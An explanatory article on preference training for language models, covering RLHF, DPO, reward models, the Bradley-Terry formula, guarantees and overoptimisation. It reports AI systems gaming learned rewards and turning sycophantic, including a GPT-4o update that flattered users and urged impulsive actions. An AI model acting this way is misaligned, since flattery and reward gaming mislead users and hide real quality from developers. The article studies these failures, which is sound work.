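# Does training on human preferences make AI models better, and what does "better" mean?

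## What is preference training, and better by what standard?

Preference training is a stage in building AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers people prefer, then adjust the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and video games, then on summarising text, and companies still use some form of it to build general-purpose assistants in 2026. Whether it makes those assistants better is hard to judge, because the people choosing between two answers cannot always tell which one is right.

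### How developers make a language model

Developers start with pretraining, in which they train the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Pretraining takes most of the computing time. For the larger of the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo 3 models, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining and about nine days for everything afterwards.

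A pretrained model can continue almost any text plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe this as a mismatch of objectives, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To address it, they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further to produce a model called InstructGPT, and most later work follows or modifies their method.

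The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this and trained on roughly 13,000 prompts. Demonstrations are expensive because someone has to write each one, and they do not show how much worse a different answer would have been. Choosing between two finished answers is usually quicker than writing one, and people can often do it for tasks they could not perform themselves. Most people, for example, can rank two jokes more easily than they can write one.

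Training on such choices is older than chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare pairs of short clips of AI systems controlling simulated robots or playing Atari games. The systems never saw the game's true score. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the systems' interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to train some complex new behaviours. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to text, using summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues then extended it from one task to nearly anything a customer might type.

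### One prompt through the last stage

Suppose a user writes that their father takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether he can have ibuprofen for a sore back. The developers have the model answer twice. The two answers usually differ because the model assigns a probability to every possible answer and each answer is sampled from those probabilities. Seen this way, the model is called a *policy*.

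Answer A is warm and well organised. It says yes, at normal doses, with food and plenty of water, and ends with a wish for the father's quick recovery. Answer B says in two blunt sentences that he shouldn't unless his doctor agrees, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. A paid rater with no medical training reads both and picks A.

That click is one piece of *preference feedback*. Companies also get it from users, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and from other AI models acting as judges. To save effort, Ouyang and colleagues had each labeler rank four to nine answers at once, which yields six to 36 pairs per prompt.

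The choices are then used to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. It is often a language model with its usual output replaced by a single number. Training pushes the score of each chosen answer above that of the rejected one. Only the gap between two scores has meaning. It predicts how raters would split, from evenly when there is no gap to nearly all picking the higher-scoring answer when the gap is wide. The click on A therefore raises A's score relative to B's, and slightly raises the scores of other answers that resemble A.

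The developers then train the policy itself. It answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the *reference policy*, the model as it was before this stage. After many rounds, the policy gives more tidy, reassuring, affirmative replies to questions about medicines, including questions no rater saw, because the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) shape its answers to all of them.

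The whole procedure, fitting a reward model to preferences and then training the policy to score highly on it, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Humans are less directly involved than the name suggests. The roughly 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for the last step had no human labels, and the responses were scored by the reward model. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) went further by downloading a ready-made reward model and taking about 76,000 prompts from a public preference dataset without using its human choices in the training. They still call this stage RLHF, which is correct by current usage.

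### Variations on the recipe

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model, making each chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It is simpler to run, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a broad move towards objectives of this type. The drawback is that the comparisons are fixed in advance. Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over DPO because they wanted feedback on the answers their policy was currently giving.

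Best-of-n draws n answers to a prompt from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and shows the user the one with the highest score. The policy itself doesn't change. With n at 16, each reply takes about sixteen times the computation. Mistakes in the reward model can still affect which answer the user sees.

Other developers keep the training method but replace the human rater. One example is the preference data for Olmo 3, which *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down. For 125,000 of the pairs, nobody compared the answers. The developers took one answer from a large model and one from a model about a fiftieth of its size, and labelled the large model's answer as the winner. For another portion, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers among answers from a pool of 23 open models. "Human preferences" is a loose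 description of either portion. The labels in the first are based on the assumption, usually a safe one, that larger models give better answers, rather than on anyone's preference.

### Where it sits in 2025 and 2026

The last stages of training now use both preference training and reinforcement learning on *verifiable rewards*. The second method applies to tasks where a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on code or comparing a sum with its known result. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, that demonstrations teach form, preference tuning teaches taste using a learned judge's scores, and verifiable rewards teach judgement using a program's checks.

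Some teams see no need for preferences when a program can check the model's answers. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) lists the DPO stage as optional in the typical recipe for reasoning models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the team left it out because every training prompt had a clear programmatic check, so a reward model would only have added noise.

Teams that keep preference training disagree about its place in the order, and the disagreement is mostly about what they want from it:

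- Ettinger and colleagues put it in the middle, after demonstrations and before verifiable rewards. They want new reasoning ability from it as well as better manners.
- In the pipeline of *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic-centred model, a preference step in the same position has a repair job. Fine-tuning on demonstrations had left the model prone to repeating itself in endless loops, and the step corrects that.
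- Chang and colleagues put it at the very end of eight stages. A learned reward is easier to game than a test suite, so they wanted the policy to spend as little time as possible under pressure from it.
- Apertus 1.5, an open model whose training stages *Represented but misread* (2026) sets out, also has DPO after reinforcement learning, with one more alignment stage behind it.

The large commercial developers disclose less, but they still use the method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company pays workers for "preference selection", and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) counts preference data used in reinforcement learning among the model's training text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe, and whether users like them.

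As programs take over the marking of mathematics and code, developers increasingly use preference training to shape advice, explanation, tone and creative writing. These have no answer key, so they are the areas where it is hardest to tell whether the training worked.

### Three things that can go up

When someone reports that preference training made a model better, the improvement may be in any of three quantities.

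*Learned reward* is the score the reward model gives. Training optimises this score directly, so a rise shows little more than that the optimisation ran properly.

*Approval* is how often people who judge an answer accept it or prefer it to another.

The *intended standard* is what one wants the answers to be, such as correct or useful, whether or not a rater can see it.

In the warfarin example, the rater approved of Answer A, and after training it also has a high learned reward. By the intended standard it is much worse than the other answer, since a man who follows it may end up in hospital with a bleed. Yet each step worked as designed. The rater gave an honest opinion, the reward model predicted that opinion accurately, and training shifted the policy toward answers with higher scores. If the rater had been a pharmacist, approval would have matched the intended standard on this prompt,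 so the size of the gap between them depends heavily on who judges the answers.

The learned reward can also diverge from what raters approve of. Suppose sympathy and headings score well, and the policy starts to answer every question about medicines with a page of both. The reward model, which had no such answers in its training data, may score them higher still, while any actual rater would find them tiresome. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) stress in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons, and that optimising against it changes which answers it has to score, so it ends up extrapolating.

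Reward models predict human preferences fairly well, though imperfectly, on the kinds of answers they were trained on. The models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data about 70% of the time, while the labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A reward model of this quality can stand in for a rater nearly as well as another rater could, at least on such answers. Four years later, Chang and colleagues still warn that with reward model scores, "a higher pointwise score does not always correspond to a better response".

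A model can win users' approval without meeting the intended standard, as happened with an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in April 2025. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and the automated tests looked good. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the strength of the users' response. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw it because it had become *sycophantic*: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause this, so the clicks were probably not the only cause. The model still passed the trial because the trial measured whether people liked it.

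Of the three quantities, only the intended standard can't be measured directly. Ouyang and colleagues wanted their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but they couldn't measure honesty, which concerns whether a model states what it believes, because they had no way to inspect its beliefs. They measured truthfulness instead, with two tests that they admit capture only a small part of it. The intended standard still matters, even though approval is easier to measure. In the warfarin case, whether the two drugs are dangerous together doesn't depend on what raters think.

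### What a claim of improvement has to name

Therefore, no one can check a claim that training made a model "better" without knowing four things, and the InstructGPT work shows how much each one matters.

1. **The standard.** While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since that was what they really cared about. An answer that helps someone do something dangerous could win under one instruction and lose under the other.
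2. **The judge.** Their labelers were contractors who had not written the prompts, and who had to guess what the customer wanted from the text alone. The customers might have chosen differently, and so might a specialist.
3. **The set of prompts.** Most came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models, and over 96% of the data was in English. The team suspected that such prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and so they ran the comparison again on prompts that people had written for GPT-3.
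4. **The model compared against.** The *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beats another's, moves with the opponent: the largest InstructGPT won 85% of the time against plain GPT-3 and 71% against GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt.

Whether preference training made a model better can depend on the task, the judge, and what the model is compared with. In the final RLHF stage of Rufus-Air, the model's win rate on a set of creative writing prompts rose from about 39% to 53%. The judge was another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and the opponent in every comparison was an early version of GPT-4. Rufus-Air improved a great deal on its previous checkpoint, but the finished version released by the developers of its base model scored 60% on the same test. Chang and colleagues also monitored Rufus-Air's score on a mathematics contest during this stage,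 and it fell by about a point. A fair summary of the evidence is that, according to Claude, RLHF made the model better at creative writing than its previous checkpoint, not that it made the model better overall.

The choice of prompts can matter as much when researchers vary the training. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares eight ways of applying reinforcement learning to the same small base model, with different mixtures of checkable and conversational prompts. It finds that gains on checkable tasks behave very differently from gains on open-ended ones, a difference that a single average over both would hide.

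Much of the argument over preference training comes from people who change only one of the four without saying so, and they can disagree even when each is right about what they measured. For example, an engineer who watches learned reward rise and a critic who checks the answers against a textbook use different standards. A company that cites its users' ratings and a doctor who reads the same transcripts rely on different judges.

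## What does preference training guarantee?

If the optimisation works, preference training is mathematically guaranteed not to lower the average learned reward. The proof takes one line and holds even if the reward model is bad. Without extra assumptions, there is no such guarantee for approval or the intended standard, and the same mathematics gives the exact condition under which training makes answers worse.

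### From choices to scores

Fitting a reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer y to answer z depends only on the difference between their scores, r(y) and r(z):

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

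A score gap of 1 means 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring answer, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 73 raters in 100 pick the warm answer about warfarin and 27 pick the blunt one, the odds are 2.7 to 1 and the gap is about 1.

Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. In practice, they minimise the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all comparisons. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. Pairs that the reward model already predicts correctly and confidently barely affect the fit, while pairs it gets wrong affect it a lot.

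The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change its predictions. The data therefore determine each prompt's scores only up to a constant, and a 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a 3 on another. If both answers to a prompt are dangerous, raters will still prefer one of them, but their choice doesn't indicate how bad that answer is.

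The gap between two answers' scores also measures how consistently raters choose one of them, not how much the choice matters. If 95% of raters prefer an answer without clumsy grammar, clumsy grammar lowers the score by about 3 points. If only 60% of raters spot a dangerous error in a dose and choose the correct answer, the error lowers the score by 0.4 points.

### The objective and its solution

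With the scores fixed, training looks for the policy p that maximises

E(r; p) − KL(p, ref) / b

Here E(r; p) is the expected learned reward when the answers come from p, and ref is the reference policy. KL(p, ref) is the KL divergence, a measure of how far p has moved. It is the average of log(p(y) / ref(y)) over answers drawn from p, in units called nats, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The number b is the optimisation strength. A small b makes movement expensive and keeps the policy near its starting point, and a large b lets training pursue reward. (Readers who turn to the papers should know that β stands for 1/b in some of them and for b in others.)

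For each prompt, this problem has an exact solution:

opt(y) = ref(y) × exp(b × r(y)) / Z

In words: take the probability the reference policy gives each answer, multiply it by exp(b times reward), and divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities again add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = (log(opt(y) / ref(y)) + log Z) / b. Putting that into the objective turns it into

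(log Z) / b − KL(p, opt) / b

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second is a penalty for differing from opt, and it is zero only when p equals opt. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives an earlier version. The constant that the data leave undetermined for each prompt doesn't affect opt, because it scales every answer's weight equally and dividing by Z removes it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state this as a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

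In the Bayesian reading, the reference policy is a prior belief and the reward is evidence. For two answers y and z, the trained policy's odds of y over z in the solution are the old odds multiplied by exp(b × (r(y) − r(z))). Since exp(r(y) − r(z)) is the raters' odds of preferring y to z, training at b = 1 multiplies the model's odds by the raters' odds. If the model used to give the warm and the blunt answer equally often, and 73% of raters prefer the warm one, the model will now give the warm one 73% of the time.

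At b = 10, the multiplier becomes exp(10), about 22,000, and the model almost never gives the blunt answer. This value is within the range that Rafailov and colleagues tried, 0.2 to 20. The model can therefore follow a preference nearly every time even though a quarter of the raters didn't share it.

### The guarantee and its proof

The reference policy is itself one of the candidates. Its divergence from itself is zero, so its value on the objective is simply E(r; ref). The optimum has at least as high a value as any candidate, so

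E(r; opt) − KL(opt, ref) / b ≥ E(r; ref)

and therefore

E(r; opt) ≥ E(r; ref) + KL(opt, ref) / b

The expected learned reward rises by at least the distance travelled divided by b. (The exact gain is this amount plus KL(ref, opt) / b, the divergence measured in the other direction.)

The proof doesn't depend on what r measures, so it would also hold for a reward model fitted to coin flips or one that counted the letter e.

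If the reward model also predicts the raters' preferences exactly, on every answer the policy might give, then raters will prefer the trained policy's answer to the reference policy's at least half the time. Real reward models meet this condition only roughly. The result holds because the reweighting makes the trained policy at least as likely as the reference policy to score above any given level, so its answer is at least as likely to be the preferred one.

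### What happens to everything else

Let g(y) be any other property of an answer: its length, say, or 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an identity for how training changes it:

E(g; opt) − E(g; ref) = Cov(g, exp(b × r)) / Z

The covariance is taken under the reference policy. It is positive when answers with more of the property tend to have higher weights exp(b × r), and negative when they tend to have lower ones. The formula follows from the average of g under the optimum, which is the reference policy's average of g × exp(b × r) divided by Z, where Z is the reference policy's average of exp(b × r). Subtracting the reference policy's average of g leaves the covariance of g and exp(b × r), divided by Z.

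Shapira and colleagues wanted to explain sycophancy, but the identity applies to any measurable property, including correctness, length and tone. It also implies, a little surprisingly, that the effect of training depends on which of the *starting* model's answers happen to score well.

Suppose the reference policy gives one of three answers to a prompt. Raters like polished answers but can't tell whether those answers are right.

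| Answer | Reference probability | Learned reward | Weight exp(r) at b = 1 | Probability × weight | Trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Polished, correct | 0.20 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Polished, wrong | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The weighted probabilities add up to Z = 1.86, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. Expected reward rises from 0.50 to 0.73, but correctness falls from 0.70 to 0.56. The policy has moved 0.11 nats, so expected reward was guaranteed to reach at least 0.61, and it is well above that. The identity also gives the fall in correctness, since the covariance is −0.26 and −0.26 / 1.86 is −0.14.

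If the reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly, the trained policy also wins 55% of its comparisons with the reference policy. A developer watching learned reward and win rate would see both improve while the model became wrong nearly half the time.

As b grows, the probability of the plain answer approaches zero and correctness falls towards 0.40. Best-of-n has this problem too, with correctness at 0.55 when n is 2 and ties are broken at random. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching identity for best-of-n, with a power of the answer's reward rank in place of the exponential.

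None of these raters prefers wrong answers; they are indifferent between the correct and wrong polished answers. Training lowers correctness because of the reference policy, whose plain answers are always correct and whose polished ones are correct only 40% of the time. A different reference policy might give plain correct, plain wrong, polished correct and polished wrong answers with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. Correctness would again start at 0.70, but training with the same reward model would raise it to about 0.75. A reward model can therefore make one model more accurate and another less accurate, so testing the reward model alone can't settle whether it is safe to use.

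The direction can also depend on b. With weak optimisation, exp(b × r) is close to 1 + b × r, and what counts is the average reward of each group. With strong optimisation, a few extreme scores take over. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and all of those have reward 1. Of the wrong answers, nine in ten have reward 0 and one in ten has reward 3, perhaps because it is wrong in a way the raters find dazzling. Correct answers score better on average, and at b = 0.5 correctness rises from 50% to 55%. At b = 1 it is 48%, and at b = 2 it is 15%. A short trial with gentle settings would have looked like a success. (Experiments on overoptimisation trace the same kind of rise and fall in real models.)

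Shapira and colleagues add, more reassuringly, that for yes-or-no properties the change is proportional to the share of reference answers that have the property times the share that don't. If a model already answers a question correctly 99% of the time, training will therefore change that rate very little, at least at moderate b.

### When quality cannot fall

If the learned reward ranks the answers to each prompt in the same order as the intended standard, whatever that standard is, preference training cannot lower the model's expected score on that standard. This holds for any value of b.

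The proof uses two answers drawn independently from the reference policy. The covariance in the identity equals half the average product of their differences in g and in exp(b × r). If the two rankings never disagree, these differences never have opposite signs, so every product is zero or positive, and so is the covariance.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves a version of this for a learned reward that equals quality exactly, and concludes that RLHF then cannot reduce welfare. By the argument above, the reward only has to rank answers in the same order as quality does. Its scores may be badly wrong about how much better one answer is than another without making the average answer worse.

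Even so, this condition is demanding, because one kind of reversed pair is enough to break it, such as the plain correct answer and the polished wrong one in the table. But the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and some errors are harmless. Gans also considers a reward that mixes true quality with a spurious feature. His formula implies that if the feature is unrelated to quality among the reference policy's answers, expected quality still cannot fall. Raters with an irrelevant taste for bullet points would slow the improvement without reversing it. Expected quality can fall when the feature tends to appear in low-quality answers.

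The case for preference training requires that high-scoring answers also be better ones, on the prompts in question and among the answers the starting model gives. This can be true even if raters are imperfect. Whether it is true is an empirical question, and the answer can differ for tone, mathematics and medical advice.

### How DPO reaches the same solution

DPO does without a reward model by using the solution in reverse. The logarithmic form above gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy: r(y) = (log(opt(y) / ref(y)) + log Z) / b. Any policy p therefore implies a set of scores, namely those for which p would be the optimum. The term with Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes a difference. This leaves

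P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−h / b)), where h = log(p(y) / ref(y)) − log(p(z) / ref(z))

The formula contains only the policy and the reference policy. DPO adjusts p to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. If there are unlimited comparisons covering every answer, and the policy can take any form, the best fit makes h / b equal to the true score gap for every pair. Only opt does that, so DPO and RLHF produce the same policy.

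Early tests supported the method. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time. It chose summaries from PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, over human-written ones 57% of the time. When human judges compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods are equivalent only when the reference policy is good enough. The problem case is a model that starts out strongly favouring the answer raters reject. If it gives that answer ten times as often as the preferred one, and raters favour the preferred one by 2.7 to 1, then at b = 1 the optimal policy still gives the rejected answer almost four times as often. DPO's loss can fall steadily as the model approaches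 that policy.

Yang and colleagues' argument establishes that neither DPO nor RLHF guarantees that the preferred answer will be the likelier one. This is a real limitation, but it seems wrong to describe it as a gap between the two methods. The substitution behind DPO is an identity, so it holds whichever answer the optimum favours, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also favours the rejected answer in the cases they describe.

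### What real training adds

All of this assumes ideal conditions. Shapira and colleagues name two of the assumptions, exact optimisation and a reward model with unlimited data. Real training meets neither, and developers then use the model on prompts that weren't in the training set.

With finite data, the learned reward is only an estimate. The guarantee still holds because it concerns the learned reward, whether or not that reward is accurate, but the reward is less closely tied to the raters' preferences. DPO has the additional problem that most pairs get a single label, which makes the raters look unanimous. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' implied rewards grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and others in which DPO's implied rewards did drift towards infinity, often leaving even preferred answers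 with almost no probability.

RLHF's guarantee can hold even when optimisation is imperfect. The proof requires only that the final policy score at least as high on the objective as the reference policy, so the guarantee still applies to a run that stops halfway if the objective has gone up. The same is true when the model can't represent the ideal solution, because it can always represent its own starting point. The covariance identity, however, describes the exact optimum and is only a guide for other policies.

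DPO loses the guarantee altogether when the model can't represent the ideal solution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves this with a small example. A policy chooses among a best answer with true reward 2, a fair one with reward 1 and a poor one with reward 0, and it starts by giving each equally often. Raising its only adjustable number makes the fair answer more common and the best answer rarer. Nearly all the comparisons are between the fair answer and the poor one.

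Raters prefer the fair answer, so DPO turns the number up, which makes the best answer less likely. At b = 0.5, the average reward drops from 1.00 to about 0.88. Unlimited, perfectly clean data wouldn't help, because the problem lies in which pairs people compared. RLHF with the correct rewards would turn the number down. Language models have billions of adjustable numbers but vastly more possible answers, so changing one answer's probability always changes others. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) points out that a small reward model often works acceptably in RLHF, while in DPO the policy itself has to serve as the reward model, so a small one isn't enough.

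The mathematical solution treats each prompt separately, so it implies nothing about prompts that were not used in training. Any effect on new prompts comes from parameters the model shares across prompts. Rafailov and colleagues tested their Reddit summarisers on news articles. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. The test compared the two methods with each other and not with the model before preference training, so it is weak evidence about whether either method still helped.

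### When preferred answers become rarer

Contrary to theory, DPO often lowers the probability of the answers raters preferred. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It can happen because the loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains. Both answers can become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster, and the lost probability must go to answers that nobody compared.

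A fall in an answer's probability isn't always a fault. In the ideal solution, an answer becomes rarer whenever its weight, exp(b × r), is below the average, Z. The better of two poor answers should therefore become rarer, so that good answers can become more common. It matters more which answers gain the lost probability, and finite data leave that largely uncontrolled.

Razin and colleagues studied the problem using a single prompt and one-token answers. They used DPO to train small models to favour one token over another when asked whether they agreed with a statement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but it shifted harmlessly to variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among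 the tokens that gained most.

Their explanation is that the model represents each token as a vector, and a DPO update pushes along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. Subtracting the vector for "No" from the vector for "Never", or the reverse, cancels what they share, including much of the negative meaning. The remaining direction may favour an unrelated or even opposite token.

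The effect also appeared in a more realistic test, in which Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had shifted probability away from the preferred refusals and towards compliance.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several possible causes, including pairs of responses that are too similar, the earlier fine-tuning stage and limited model capacity. It also notes that several groups found that DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct and displaced probability is likely to go to a wrong one.

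Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to the loss itself. They prove that DPO's loss fits two different optimisation problems equally well. One is the intended problem, and the other penalises drift only on answers in the dataset. In the second, the best policy cuts the probability of every answer in the dataset, preferred or not, to at most 37% of its original value, as long as some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. That condition is easy to meet, because the dataset contains two answers per prompt and there are countless others.

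A common remedy is to add to the loss a supervised term that directly rewards the preferred answer. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the fall was largely absent in training with such a term, although there was no run without it for comparison. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, removing the pairs whose two answers the model represented most similarly prevented the collapse more effectively than the supervised term did.

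## Can a model be trained too hard on preferences?

Yes, training for more learned reward often makes answers better for a while and then worse, even when the optimisation works as intended. Researchers call training past the turning point *overoptimisation*. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

### A model in place of the raters

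Finding the turning point with human raters would be expensive, because detecting small changes in quality at many points along a training run takes a great many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the truth. Scores used this way are called a *gold reward*.

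The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the small model's score and the gold score. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

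They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-16 spends 1.84 nats, best-of-1,000 spends 5.9 and best-of-60,000 spends 10. (Strictly, the formula gives an upper bound, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?*) Two simple curves fit the gain in gold reward:

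- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants fitted to each method and reward model. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it is β times that distance. It returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

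Both curves are fairly flat near the top, so a small overshoot does little harm. Optimizing to twice the peak's KL divergence loses about 17% of the maximum gain for best-of-n and 8% for reinforcement learning. KL divergence isn't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it to get the same improvement and also reached a higher level before quality fell.

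Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty is supposed to guard against this problem, but in these runs it worked no better than ending training early. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a heavier penalty just made the policy stop sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

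### Why quality rises and then falls

Part of the explanation is luck. Suppose the learned reward equals true quality plus random noise that has nothing to do with quality. Picking the highest-scoring answers then picks good answers and also lucky ones. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the expected quality of an answer with a given learned reward is

average quality + (learned reward − its average) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

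If the noise has the same variance as quality, half of any rise in learned reward is a real gain in quality, and if it has three times the variance, a quarter is. For the same reason, the top scorer in an exam is likely to do a little worse in a resit.

The ratio is never negative, however, so this kind of noise makes the improvement smaller than it looks but can't turn it into a decline. Gao and colleagues did see a decline, so they concluded that something else also contributed.

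They think the most likely cause is how the reward model extrapolates to answers unlike any in its training data. If the longer answers in that data were usually better, for example, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores.

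This explains both halves of the curve. Early in training, the policy's answers resemble the ones raters compared, and the reward model mostly scores them correctly. Later, the policy's typical answer is unlike anything the raters saw.

Stronger optimisation also magnifies errors that the reward model had from the start. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the same covariance identity as Shapira and colleagues and use it to compare training on a gold reward with training on an imperfect one. They show that the gap between the two grows exponentially with the size of the error and with b, the optimisation strength. If the reward model overrates an answer by 2 points, the error multiplies the answer's weight, exp(b × r), by about 7 at b = 1 and by about 22,000 at b = 5.

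### Errors that are occasionally enormous

Noise can do more damage when it is sometimes extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study learned rewards whose errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that with such errors, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while its answers are no better than the reference policy's.

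A policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the reference policy by behaving like it nearly all the time and very occasionally giving an answer with an absurdly high score. Suppose the chance of a scoring error above t is 1/t³, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. Raising the frequency of those errors to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward and about 0.15 nats to the KL divergence from the reference policy. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 answers instead adds at least as much reward but only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, the first change would add about 10 nats.

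A KL penalty therefore does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality itself has no ceiling.

They also checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Even a deliberate search for high-scoring strings found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the reward by about 0.02.

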